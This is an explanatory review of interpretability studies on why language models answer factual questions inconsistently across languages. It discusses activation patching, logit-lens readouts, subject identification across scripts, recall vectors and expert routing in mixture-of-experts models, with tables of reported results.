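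| Content of the copied state | Language spoken in Germany, in English | Capital of Germany, in Spanish | Official language of France, in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific to its question | German | Berlín | francés |
| Relation only | Berlin | Berlín | París |
| Output language only | German | Berlin | French |
| Relation and output language | Berlin | Berlin | Paris |
| Object, without an output language | Paris | París | París |
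| Object and output language | Paris | Paris | Paris |

In the all-English design, copying from successively later layers changed answers such as "German" first to "Berlin" and then to "Paris", so the final token holds the relation before the object. The switch to "Paris" occurred at the layers where the extraction counts peaked. If the final token had held the object earlier in a form that the lens cannot read, copying its state from earlier layers would already have produced "Paris".

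The design with two capitals tests whether the language arrives before the object. If the object came first, a state copied from the right layer would carry France's capital but no language, and the Spanish question would yield "París". If the language came first, the answer would be "Berlin", Germany's capital in English. Answers like "Berlin" were common, while answers like "París" were rare. Copying a state from the middle layers often left the correct answer, "Berlín", about as probable as before, and in some languages made it more probable. At that depth, the English state supplied a usable relation, but the model still took the subject and the language from the Spanish prompt.

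In the last design, the subject is France in both prompts. "París" now suggests that the relation transferred without the language, and "French" suggests that the language transferred without the relation. The figures below are the percentages of prompt pairs for which patching produced each type of answer, for selected languages.

| Model and language of the second question | Two capitals: "Berlin" | Two capitals: "París" | Two relations: "París" | Two relations: "French" |
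|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM, Spanish | 34.2 | 5.0 | 41.7 | 2.8 |
| EuroLLM, Russian | 63.5 | 4.6 | 61.7 | 9.3 |
| EuroLLM, Korean | 75.7 | 0.1 | 71.4 | 5.1 |
| EuroLLM, Vietnamese | 16.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| XGLM, Spanish | 26.0 | 0.7 | 18.0 | 3.7 |
| XGLM, Russian | 51.4 | 2.2 | 64.8 | 4.1 |
| mT5, Spanish | 21.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| mT5, Russian | 36.1 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

The last design is ambiguous on its own, because "París" would also appear if the state held the object without a language. The two-capitals design makes that unlikely, since it almost never produced an object without its language. For XGLM and EuroLLM, the combined results give the order as relation first, then language, then object. Vietnamese is an exception in EuroLLM, but it was not one of the model's training languages, and the last two percentages come from only about 100 pairs each.

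In mT5, the decoder picks up the relation in layers 15 to 21 and the language at about the same time, in layers 15 to 19. Fierro and colleagues suggest this follows from the architecture. In a decoder-only model, the representations of the earlier words are still changing as the final token gathers information, so the model learns to collect each item at the layer where it is clearest. The mT5 decoder can read the encoder's finished output at every layer, so it does not need to collect the items in stages.

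Fierro and colleagues describe the final token's state, just before extraction, as a function vector. Todd and colleagues introduced the term for an average of the outputs of certain attention heads, which can make a model carry out a task in a new context. In Fierro and colleagues' account, the function is something like "give the capital, in English", and the later layers apply it to whichever subject the prompt contains. A function built from an English question about France worked on the Spanish name for Germany, which is good evidence that the model represents subjects in a form several languages share. The Anthropic team also compares its features for opposites and synonyms to function vectors.

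### Does the language come before the object or after it?

Fierro and colleagues find that the model encodes the output language before it recalls the object. This seems to contradict the English-pivot account, in which the model first recalls the object, largely in English, and then translates it into the output language.

Fierro and colleagues and Dumas and colleagues also use different terms, which mostly explains why each group describes the other's results as showing a different order. In the experiment at issue, Dumas and colleagues copied the final token's state from a German-to-Italian prompt about a book into a French-to-Chinese prompt about a lemon. With states from layers 0 to 11 of LLaMA2, the answer remained the Chinese for "lemon". States from layers 12 to 16 changed it to "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and states from later layers changed it to "libro", the Italian for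 "book". The language therefore arrived before the concept. Both prompts asked for a translation, so the experiment could not show when information about the task arrives. The concept here corresponds to the object in a factual question, so the two studies agree that the language arrives before the object.

The order is less clear in some other models. In Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5, fewer answers combined the old concept with the new language, which Dumas and colleagues take as a sign that the two computations overlap more.

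Differences between models may explain some of the conflicting evidence for an English pivot, but not all of it. Heavily English models may use a pivot while more balanced ones do not: LLaMA2's training data is about 90% English, while XGLM and EuroLLM were trained on 30 and 35 languages. But both findings also occur in the same model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, with the same form of translation prompt. Wendler and colleagues saw English lead in this model until shortly before the output. When Dumas and colleagues patched it, they found that the final token carries the output language from about layer 12 and the concept from about layer 16, yet the English word leads in the lens readout for many more layers.

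The difference between the instruments explains more. Suppose the hidden state is the sum of a part o for the object and a part g for the output language. The lens then gives token t, with row w(t) in the output matrix, the score

score(t) = w(t) · o + w(t) · g

If g lies mostly in directions that don't affect token scores, the ranking depends on o alone, and "Ottawa" comes first because o lies closest to English. Patching copies both o and g and lets the later layers act on them, so it can reveal g even where the lens cannot. Token energy is low in the middle layers of LLaMA2, which means that much of the hidden state there has little effect on token scores and could contain a component like g.

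On this reading, the information that the answer should be in Chinese reaches the final token before the object does. The object then arrives in a shared form close to English, and the last layers use the language information to convert it into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues had allowed for this when they suggested that the concept space also holds information about the target language.

Fierro and colleagues make the stronger claim that extracting the object is itself language-specific. Their patching results don't establish this. An answer of "Berlin" shows that the language was present before the object, but not whether the model used the language to find the object or only to word it. Their extraction counts offer some support, since individual blocks do write answers directly in the language of the question. But the counts include only matches with the final output, so they would exclude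 a block that supplied a city's English name in answer to a Russian question if later layers then translated it. Such cases might help explain the low extraction rates in some languages, though Fierro and colleagues suggest that the cause may be their strict criterion, which considers only the top word.

The states were copied only from English, which raises another doubt. "Berlin" might appear because the copied state contained an instruction to answer in English, or because copying removed the Spanish instruction and the model defaulted to English. Claude 3.5 Haiku has such a default, so other models may well have one too. Even if a default explains "Berlin", the later layers did not restore Spanish, which suggests that the model has normally finished collecting the output language by that point. A default is also unlikely to explain everything, because the translation experiment produced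 the same order with Italian and Chinese as its output languages. Fierro and colleagues did not copy a Spanish state into an English question. If doing so produced "Berlín", the state must have carried Spanish.

Patching detects the layer after which the model stops renewing a piece of information, which may be well after the information first arrives. For example, if the final token picks up the language at layer 5 but keeps collecting it from the prompt until layer 20, a state copied into another prompt at layer 10 will soon take on that prompt's language. This could be why Transformer Circuits Thread reports language features at the final token in the first few layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, before the features for "opposite", while Fierro and colleagues find the relation settled before the language.

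Fierro and colleagues examined only correct answers, and the order may differ when recall fails. Wang and colleagues examined errors and attribute them to the late change of language. But if information about the output language reaches the final token before the object does, it could already affect which object the model retrieves. A Chinese question might then lead to "Toronto" because the instruction to answer in Chinese strengthened a wrong association during retrieval, even though "Ottawa" was the lens's top candidate for several layers. To distinguish that case from a failed translation, researchers would need to take questions the model gets wrong, change the language information before extraction, and see whether the object changes along with the language.

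## Do answers go wrong when the model identifies the subject?

The Spanish name for Canada, "Canadá", differs from the English name by one accent, while the Chinese name, 加拿大, shares no characters with it. If the early layers fail to turn 加拿大 into a hidden state that represents Canada, the early MLP blocks add another country's attributes, or hardly any, and attention then selects a capital from those. Retrieval and conversion could both work normally on this wrong input and still produce a wrong answer.

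Few large models are likely to misidentify Canada. The hypothesis is more plausible for small towns, minor writers and other subjects whose names rarely appear in a given script.

### Translation as a test of identification

Liu and colleagues tested the hypothesis, using the term "entity alignment" to mean that a model maps an entity's names in different languages into one shared space. They examined 12 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, three each from the LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. The OLMo models were trained mostly on English text, and the others on text in many languages. The questions came from KLAR, which covers 17 languages and so 136 language pairs.

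To measure alignment, they asked each model to translate the names of subjects and objects, after showing it three examples such as the Japanese and English names of France. For languages A and B, the subject score is the average accuracy in the two directions:

subject alignment(A, B) = [accuracy(A → B) + accuracy(B → A)] ÷ 2

The object score works the same way. Across the 136 pairs, consistency tended to increase with alignment. In every model, the correlation exceeded 0.7 for subjects and 0.5 for objects, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

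The hypothesis predicts such a correlation, but so does a simpler explanation. A model trained on little Hebrew text will translate Hebrew names badly and answer Hebrew questions badly, even if neither weakness causes the other. The 136 pairs also come from only 17 languages, so one weak language lowers the results for 16 of them.

Translation is also an imperfect test of identification. To translate "Canada" into Chinese, the model must identify the country and then write its Chinese name, so an error may come from the output stage. A model can also succeed without identifying anything, by copying the name, because many names are spelled alike in several European languages. The object scores show how much output matters. Consistency between two languages almost never exceeded their object alignment, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because both tasks require the model to produce the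 object in each language.

### How many failures involve a name the model cannot translate?

Liu and colleagues also classified each fact separately for each language pair, which gives about 356,000 cases per model. A case counts as aligned if the model correctly translates the subject or the object in at least one direction. It counts as consistent if the model answers the question correctly in both languages. Fewer than 10% of the non-aligned cases were consistent, and in the Gemma and Qwen models, over 99% of the consistent cases were aligned. Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment acts as a prerequisite or bottleneck for consistency.

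The second figure is not very informative for the largest models. Gemma 12B aligned more than 99% of all cases, so more than 99% of its consistent cases would be aligned even if alignment were unrelated to consistency. The share of failures that involve misalignment is more useful. The last column below gives an upper limit on that share, calculated from the published counts by treating every non-aligned case as a failure.

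| Model | Consistent cases | Aligned cases | Largest possible share of failures that are non-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 64% | over 99% | about 1% |
| LLaMA 8B | 60% | 99% | about 1% |
| LLaMA 1B | 38% | 94% | 10% |
| Qwen 1.7B | 32% | 91% | 14% |
| OLMo 13B | 24% | 88% | 15% |
| OLMo 1B | 12% | 59% | 46% |

In Gemma 12B and LLaMA 8B, then, almost every failure concerns a fact for which the model managed at least one of the translations. Misalignment in this sense could explain a large share of the failures only in OLMo 1B. (Failures here include facts that the model gets wrong in both languages. The usual measure of consistency leaves those out and gives Gemma 12B a score of 0.78.)

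However, the loose definition of alignment may hide many failures to identify the subject. If a question asks for the official language of an obscure town, the case counts as aligned as long as the model can translate "French", whether or not it recognises the town. Official languages make up 602 of KLAR's 2,619 facts. The counts therefore don't rule out errors at the subject stage, but they give little support to the idea that such errors cause most failures in the stronger multilingual models.

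### Putting the English name into the question

Liu and colleagues then changed the prompts in two ways. In a Japanese question about France, they either replaced フランス with "France" or added "France" in brackets after it. If the model had trouble identifying the subject from its Japanese name, the English name should help.

Giving the model the subject's English name improved accuracy, though by very different amounts across models. In OLMo 13B, average accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.54 when the English name replaced the original and to 0.56 when it was added alongside the original. In Gemma 12B, it rose from 0.73 to 0.75 and 0.76, respectively. The gains shrank with model size in the three multilingual families but grew in the OLMo family. One plausible explanation is that a larger OLMo model has stored many more facts from English text but cannot retrieve them from a foreign name, while a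 larger Gemma model already recognises most of the names.

English names could also help after the model has identified the subject. A model might identify フランス correctly and still have a stronger link to "Paris" from the English word, since it learned most of its facts in English sentences. Liu and colleagues compare their prompts to the steering vectors of Lu and colleagues, which aim to engage an English-centred recall process. In Liu and colleagues' logit-lens curves, the correct object ranked higher when the prompt included the English name, especially in later layers. The curves don't separate the two explanations, because better identification and better retrieval would both have that effect. The hidden states at the subject's position would be more informative, but the curves don't cover them.

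Liu and colleagues also tested Spanish and Japanese names in place of English ones. The table shows accuracy averaged over the question languages.

| Name in the prompt | LLaMA 8B | OLMo 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| English, replacing the original | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| English, added | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Spanish, replacing the original | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Spanish, added | 0.75 | 0.53 |
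| Japanese, replacing the original | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Japanese, added | 0.73 | 0.45 |

Spanish names worked nearly as well as English ones, perhaps because many are spelled the same in both languages. Replacing the original name with a Japanese one made answers worse, which fits the idea that these models identify subjects less reliably from Japanese. But adding a Japanese name alongside the original helped slightly in both models, so part of the benefit of adding a name may come from naming the subject twice.

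Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency … using IndicKLAR*, found a much larger effect when they put more of the question into English. They translated KLAR into 18 Indian languages and, for 11 of them, also wrote mixed questions that keep the Indian grammar and script but use English content words. Accuracy was up to 0.50 below English on questions entirely in an Indian language, but within about 0.05 of English on the mixed questions. Because the mixed questions put both the subject and the relation into English, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the subject.

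Another of their prompts told the model to convert the question into English internally and output only the answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 18% for Indo-Aryan languages and 14% for Dravidian ones, although the question still gave the subject only in its Indian script. So for at least some of these questions, the model could identify the subject from that name but had not made use of that ability. Odia, for which the models probably had little training text, hardly improved.

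### A foreign name in an English sentence

In the reverse experiment, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only the subject's name with its equivalent in each of 52 other languages. They compared the model's top candidates for the next word with those for the all-English statement. Because the relation and the expected answer stay in English, a difference is more likely to come from the name than it would be in a fully translated question.

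Names in non-Latin scripts changed the predictions more than names in Latin script. Ai and colleagues compared script, language family and geography, and found that script mattered most in the Llama 3 models and in XLM-R, an older model that fills in missing words. Models with a separate encoder and decoder, such as mT5, did better. As a baseline, they also ran the statements with no subject. For Arabic and Tamil, the scores through the layers came close to this baseline, as if the model got little more from the foreign name than from a blank.

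This is better evidence than the translation scores for a fault at the subject. However, the comparison covers the model's entire vocabulary, so if a Tamil name prompts the model to give the right country in Tamil, the score falls just as it would for a wrong country. In Llama 3.1 8B, agreement with the all-English statement began recovering in the middle layers and then dropped at the last layer, which could be a sign of the model switching languages in this way.

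### The same people in two scripts

*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) asks models whether two names, such as George Eliot and Mary Anne Evans, belong to the same person. The model replies with a letter that stands for yes or no, so it doesn't have to produce an answer in any particular language. The 601 pairs of names all have established spellings in the Latin alphabet and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Each pair also has a second question about two different people, usually with the same occupation. The wording of the questions stays fixed while the script of the names varies.

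With Marathi questions, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of matching pairs when both names were in Latin script and 8.5% when both were in Devanagari. It rejected almost all non-matching pairs in both scripts. With English questions, it recognised 56.3% and 28.2% of matching pairs respectively, so asking in Marathi cannot account for the gap. In a smaller set of 374 pairs, Gopal and colleagues found an even wider gap between Latin script and Malayalam script, which is used for an unrelated Indian language.

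The task is harder than identification alone. Both names in a pair are in the same script, so the model has to recall a fact, such as that George Eliot was Mary Anne Evans. A separate measurement comes closer to subject resolution. Gopal and colleagues fed the model each Devanagari name by itself and checked whether the nearest hidden state among those of the 601 Latin candidates belonged to the same name. At layer 3, the best layer, it did for roughly half of the names (51% and 46% for the two names in each pair). Longer names were matched less often. At layer 8, the rate was 41% for names of up to ten tokens and 17% for names of more than twenty.

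Devanagari names take up about three times as many tokens as Latin ones in this model, so long token sequences are an obvious possible cause of the errors. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) also argues that script affects a model through tokenization. Gopal and colleagues tested the idea with five automatic methods of spelling the names in Latin letters. These cut the average length from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but accuracy did not reliably recover. The automatic spellings matched the established ones for less than 5% of names (one method turned George Eliot into "jorja iliyata"). Ai and colleagues likewise found that transliteration did not help, and Mazumder and colleagues found that it helped far less than English words did, so the familiar spelling seems to matter more than the alphabet.

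To find where the script makes a difference, Gopal and colleagues copied hidden states from runs with at least one Latin name into runs with two Devanagari names. They used only pairs that the model recognised with the Latin spelling and missed without it, which left 12 Marathi, 15 Hindi and 24 English questions for the final test. They measured the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Copying the state at the second name, in layers 10 to 18 of 28, raised this difference by 2.7 to 3.2 points on average. The effect peaked around layers 16 and 17 and nearly vanished at layer 18. Copying the state at the first name changed the difference by less than 0.3 points. When they copied the states at both names and the question mark throughout layers 12 to 17, between 50% and 71% of the wrong answers became correct.

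Two control experiments suggest that this is not where the model identifies people. In the first, swapping the two names left the effect at the second position. The model can first attend to both names from that position, so the middle layers there probably compare them. In the second control, the copied state came from a question about the wrong people. In Marathi, the state from the question about the correct people raised the score by 2.1 points more than the state from the question about the wrong people. In Hindi and English, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the people's identity.

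### Does a repair add knowledge or only change the threshold?

A model can judge identity well and still answer badly. Suppose its yes-minus-no scores are −1 and −2 for two matching pairs and −6 and −7 for two non-matching pairs. The model answers no to all four because every score is negative, even though both matching pairs score higher than both non-matching pairs. Adding 4 to every score corrects the two wrong answers without giving the model any new information.

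Much of Qwen's trouble with Devanagari is of this kind. Gopal and colleagues measured the ranking as the chance that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one. For Malayalam names, this chance was 92.5%, although the model answered yes to only 5.3% of the matching pairs. They also added the same constant, chosen on a separate set of Marathi questions, to every score. This raised the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%. A classifier they trained on hidden states from Latin-script names reached 93.3% on Devanagari names, so the constant closed 87% of the gap between the model and the classifier.

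The same test applies to repairs inside the model. Using 361 training pairs, Gopal and colleagues computed how the state at the second name changes, on average, when either name switches to Latin script. They then added the resulting vectors at layers 12 to 17 for new pairs of names. The vectors mostly made the model more likely to say yes. Recognition of matching pairs in Marathi rose from 6.5% to 33.5%, and the model still rejected 98.5% of the other pairs, but adding a constant to the final score gave almost the same result, 31.2% and 98.8%. The vectors barely changed the ranking once the researchers averaged over the three wordings, although they improved it for two of the wordings separately. They also raised accuracy for names already in Latin script, from 34.0% to 62.9%.

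Qwen still ranks pairs better in Latin script, by about 4 percentage points in Marathi, but this difference is much smaller than the gap in accuracy. The numbers don't carry over to questions such as the capital of Canada, which have no yes-or-no threshold. Even for those questions, though, an intervention can raise accuracy at a given layer without supplying what the model lacked there. The same caution applies to the linear shortcut that Wang and colleagues propose for faults near the output.

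### Script in reasoning models

Large recent models that write out their reasoning before answering still have difficulty transferring knowledge across scripts. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five of them, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, on two sets of questions about local knowledge. Each question has a source language, the one in which the fact is most likely to appear in training text. After controlling for the model, the source language and the model's reading comprehension in the question's language, they estimated that a script shared by the question's language and the source language raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 percentage points in one set and 13 in the other. After they also accounted for script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages belonged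 to the same family, or even whether they were the same language.

To test whether names were responsible, they wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning themselves, either with the subject's name in the source language or, as a control, without it. Averaged over three models, including the name raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they matched. It narrowed the gap between these two kinds of question from 6.6 points to 4.1 in Qwen3-235B, from 5.5 to 4.4 in GPT-OSS-120B, and from 7.5 to 6.5 in GLM-4.5-Air, which are reductions of between an eighth and two fifths.

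Even that may overstate the models' own failure to identify subjects. Many obscure names have no settled spelling in another script, so some of the questions are ambiguous for any reader. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their statistical analysis but regard the experiment with names as unaffected. Yet supplying the original name removes this ambiguity, and would help most when the scripts differ. The original name could also help the model retrieve the fact, as the English names in KLAR could, because the model probably learned the fact from sentences that contain that name.

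In their last experiment, they trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about which original name a transliterated name might stand for. Accuracy improved modestly, mostly on questions that crossed scripts. The examples were not meant to teach the facts in the test, so the models must already have stored some facts they had failed to retrieve from the name as written.

However, a barrier between scripts could also arise when the model retrieves the fact. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) reports that languages with the same script share the most representations of facts. A model might recognise a monastery from both its Serbian and its English name but have stored the founding date only in a form it can retrieve when asked in Serbian. A better name would then help the model retrieve the date rather than identify the monastery.

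### Names that transfer and names that do not

Fierro and colleagues conclude from patching experiments that representations of subjects are largely independent of language, which seems to conflict with the evidence for a fault at the subject. But their experiments replaced only the final token's state and left the subject's state as the Russian or Korean prompt had produced it. The result shows that later layers can use such a state when it represents the subject well.

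Their restriction to correctly answered facts matters here too. It left EuroLLM with 2,332 facts in English and 308 in Korean. The model would seldom have answered correctly about a Korean name it could not identify, so few such names would be among the 308.

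## Do answers go wrong when the fact is retrieved?

A model that recognises 加拿大 as Canada still has to retrieve the capital, and this step may succeed in English but fail in Chinese. A failed retrieval produces the same output as not having stored the fact, so a study of this stage also needs evidence that the model has stored it.

Lu and colleagues attribute most errors to retrieval. They studied Llama-3.2-3B, an open Meta model with 28 layers, using 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish (2,862 triples). The facts cover ten relations, including a country's currency, a musician's instrument and the colour of an object. OpenAI's o1 model drafted the facts and prompts, and the researchers checked them by hand.

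Llama answered 508 of 2,385 prompts (21.3%) correctly in the five languages other than English. Lu and colleagues sorted the 1,877 errors by the logit lens's top candidate at the final token position after layer 21. In 21.7% of the errors, the top candidate was the correct English answer, but the model then failed to output it in the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the top candidate was something else. These percentages cover all five languages, but the curves plotted for the two groups come from Japanese prompts.

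The larger figure shows only that the English answer was not on top at layer 21, and reading a later layer changes the split. The English answer was also not on top at layer 21 for 123 of the 508 correct answers (24%), so its absence doesn't prove that retrieval failed.

The 78.3% also includes facts that the model may never have learned. On the half of the data that Lu and colleagues held out for testing, Llama answered 61.3% of the questions correctly in English and 20.1% in other languages. If it also failed in every other language on the facts it missed in English, those facts would account for nearly half of the non-English errors. Wang and colleagues limited their error analysis to facts the model gets right in English, but Lu and colleagues did not.

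### Does the relation reach the final token?

Lu and colleagues trace the missing answers to a step they call relation propagation. In the prompt "The official religion in Thailand is", "religion" should become the lens's top candidate at the final token position in the middle layers, and "Buddhism" should then replace it. At layer 16, the top candidate expressed the relation in 43.30% of English prompts and 32.65% of non-English prompts. For both groups, correct answers in English became more common from layer 15 and peaked at layer 21, but they were much rarer for the non-English prompts.

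Lu and colleagues conclude that non-English prompts only partly engage the English recall mechanism. Attention knockout supports a common mechanism, because blocking the final token's attention to the subject or relation words did the most damage in layers 10 to 20 in both English and the other languages.

There is less evidence that weak relation propagation causes the errors. The relation readings differ by 11 percentage points, while accuracy differs by 41. Even in English, the relation did not reach the top at layer 16 in more than half of the prompts. The count also relies on English relation words and their synonyms, so it would miss a relation that the final token encodes in a less readable form.

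A test of attention heads relies less on readable words. Each attention block in this model has 24 heads, which can gather different information in parallel. For each relation, Lu and colleagues used activation patching to find the five heads that contribute most to correct English answers. They then switched those heads off for non-English prompts. The answer's score dropped sharply on prompts the model had answered correctly but hardly changed on those it had answered incorrectly.

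Correct answers in other languages therefore depend on some of the same heads as correct English answers. Wrong answers don't depend on these heads, but the experiment cannot show why, because the result would be the same whether the model had misidentified the subject or had never learned the fact.

### A vector made from worked examples

To engage the English mechanism more strongly, Lu and colleagues built what they call a recall vector:

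1. They put five solved examples before each question in a training set. A question about South Korea's main religion, for instance, follows the main religions of five other countries.
2. They run the model and record the final token's hidden state at layer 3.
3. They average these states over all the relations and languages, which blurs out the individual facts.
4. They double the average and add it, at layer 3, to the final token's state for a new question that has no examples.

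The layer and the factor come from a search over layers 0 to 5 and factors 1 to 5, using a separate set of questions. The search stopped at layer 5, so it cannot show that layer 3 is a better place to intervene than the middle layers. The method subtracts nothing from the average, so the vector contains everything the example prompts have in common, including their format.

The table shows how often the correct English answer led in the middle layers and how often the final answer was correct, in percent.

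| Language of the question | English answer leads, before | English answer leads, with vector | Final answer correct, before | Final answer correct, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17.9 | 41.8 | 2.4 | 36.3 |
| Japanese | 11.7 | 50.0 | 6.5 | 31.5 |
| Korean | 19.0 | 43.6 | 10.5 | 29.0 |
| French | 53.6 | 56.4 | 46.4 | 46.0 |
| Spanish | 46.0 | 66.4 | 36.2 | 54.0 |
| English | 56.1 | 68.2 | 61.3 | 72.2 |

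The vector also made the relation appear at the final token more often than five examples in the prompt did. On questions the model had previously got wrong, switching off the English heads now reduced the answer's score. Average accuracy in the five other languages almost doubled, from 20.1% to 39.4%, so the model probably held many of the facts it had failed to produce. Some of the gain may be luck, because relations such as colour and religion have few plausible answers, and a model that merely starts naming religions will sometimes name the right one.

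The vector raised accuracy by 11 points in English, compared with an average of 19 in the other languages, and French did not improve. The gap between English and the rest narrowed only from 41 points to 33. Much of what the vector corrects is therefore not specific to non-English questions. The English gain also shows that a wrong English answer doesn't always mean the fact is missing from the model.

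### What can a change at layer 3 show about retrieval?

A change at layer 3 affects the input to every later layer. The improvement shows that the middle layers can retrieve many of these facts given a suitable state, which suggests that the original problem begins earlier. Lu and colleagues attribute it to errors in recognising the task and identifying the relation words.

The recall vector also improved a much later stage. When the correct English answer led in the middle layers, the model gave the correct final answer in 39.6% of cases without the vector and 61.1% with it, averaged over the five languages. The vector may simply make it clearer that the prompt calls for a short factual answer, which would help at both stages. Nadaf likewise concluded that vectors added in early layers act as instructions to carry out a task.

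Some prompts leave the task unclear. The Japanese example for animal classification, 象は生物学的に分類される, is already a complete sentence meaning "Elephants are biologically classified", and the Korean version has the same flaw. A model that responds to such a prompt by starting a new sentence hasn't failed to retrieve "mammal". Five worked examples would show the model what kind of answer to give, and a vector made from such examples could have a similar effect.

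Prompting with five examples worked better than the vector. Lu and colleagues expected this, because the examples contain information about the relation and language, while the vector averages over both. But examples can clarify the task, the answer format and the output language, so their success doesn't show that retrieval was the stage that failed.

The improvement extends beyond one dataset. Lu and colleagues combined the recall vector with a second vector for translating the answer and tested the pair on KLAR. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 languages they evaluated, with gains of 36.5 points in Japanese and 29.5 in Chinese. The pair also helped Qwen-2.5-3B in most languages, though not in Dutch or Vietnamese.

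### Shared facts and misdirected attention

A two-step question gives retrieval more chances to fail. Qwen2.5-7B answers "Washington" when asked in English for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship, but "Toronto" when asked in Italian. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap* (2026), used such questions to test whether the model lacks the facts or fails to retrieve them.

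They translated 82,020 two-step questions into seven languages and traced the computation on a sample of 100. Their method compares a run that gives the right answer with one that gives a wrong answer. If f is the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, the effect of copying one component's activity from the successful run into the failing run is

effect = [f(patched run) − f(failing run)] ÷ [f(successful run) − f(failing run)]

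Suppose f is 3 in the successful run, −2 in the failing run and 1 after the patch. The effect is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, so the patched component accounts for a large part of the difference. Testing every component this way would take too many runs, so Sun and colleagues estimate each effect by multiplying how much the component differs between the runs by how sensitive the score is to a small change in it. They repeat the calculation backwards through the network to find which earlier components feed the important ones.

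The components include neurons, the units that make up an MLP block, and many of the important ones were the same across languages. One in layer 21 responds to the United States, and one in layer 24 activates just before the word "Washington". English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic also shared 70% of their ten most important attention heads. In the Anna Faris example, a shared head draws on neurons for America in English but on neurons for Canada in Italian. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has the facts but that its attention heads route information wrongly.

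Their causal tests show that these components matter. Switching off 50 of the neurons, or the top 40 heads, reduced accuracy from about 87% to nearly zero, while switching off random ones had little effect. When they disabled the whole set of neurons and restored only 500 from the circuit, about 0.2% of the total, accuracy recovered to more than 60%.

These tests concern answers that the model normally gets right. In the closest test of a wrong answer, researchers amplified the America neurons during the Italian run, which changed the answer from "Toronto" to "Washington". This shows that the model can get from America to Washington in Italian. But because the researchers supplied the country themselves, the test doesn't show whether the head selected Canada over America or received only Canada from earlier layers. Even if the model did use Canada as the country, that would not fully explain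 "Toronto", since the capital of Canada is Ottawa.

Sun and colleagues also trained only the top 40 heads, using 2,000 questions the model had answered correctly in English but incorrectly in Japanese. Accuracy on new Japanese questions rose from 10.0% to 20.3%, and the average over all eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. They interpret the gains in other languages as a sign that the training repaired a shared mechanism. But training the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead raised Japanese accuracy to 17.1% and the average to 17.6%, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't require the heads that supposedly cause the errors.

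Selecting questions that a model answers correctly in English but incorrectly in Japanese is a reasonable way to exclude facts it never learned, apart from lucky guesses. The test set wasn't restricted in this way. Accuracy on it was only 23.0% in English and averaged 14.2% in the other seven languages. The model gets most of the questions wrong even in English, and for those the study provides no evidence that it knows the facts.

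### Which parts of the model do only the successful languages use?

In many recent models, each MLP block is divided into smaller blocks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) look for experts that a model uses more in languages where it answers a question correctly than in languages where it answers wrongly.

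They tested GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and route each token to eight of them. The 783 questions were available in 12 to 42 languages, depending on the dataset. For each model, they discarded the questions it got wrong in every language (292 for GLM and 358 for Qwen) and the few it always got right. This left 482 questions for GLM and 419 for Qwen that the model got right in some languages and wrong in others.

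For each expert, Bandarkar and colleagues averaged its share of the routing over the whole text and subtracted its usual share in that language. They then tested whether the result was reliably higher in the successful languages. The subtraction matters because routing differs between languages whatever the question. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) reports almost no overlap between the experts that high-resource and low-resource languages use most. Without the subtraction, the comparison could pick out experts that serve high-resource languages. Bandarkar and colleagues also excluded experts that were prominent across many questions.

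The method identified about 20 experts per question in GLM and 17 in Qwen, out of roughly 6,000 in each model. The table shows the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong when the researchers switched off different sets of experts.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those identified for the question | 48.0 | 35.5 |
| Those identified for a different question | 7.3 | 7.4 |
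| Random set of the same size | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The difference between the first two rows is good evidence that many of the experts matter for particular facts. GLM lost 18% of the facts in every language. The experts were spread across the layers, with a slight concentration in layers 26 to 40 of GLM and no such trend in Qwen. This doesn't fit with retrieval happening at one depth. But the search excluded the first and last layers, so the results cannot rule out faults there.

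The reverse intervention, making the router favour the identified experts in all languages, did not improve accuracy. The researchers suggest that the failing languages lack information from earlier layers that the experts need, so using the wrong experts could be a consequence of an earlier fault. They also caution that an expert may help with some part of retrieval without storing the fact. Because the routing averages include the output, some of the identified experts may be responding to the correct answer once the model has begun writing it.

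*RA-MoE* (2026) provides related evidence from school mathematics problems that a model solves in English, Chinese and Spanish but not in Japanese. In the three successful languages, a common set of experts received nearly equal shares of the routing (0.184, 0.183 and 0.175). The paper suggests that performance differences may partly come from how well inputs in each language reach these experts, but similar routing among the successful languages doesn't show what went wrong in Japanese.

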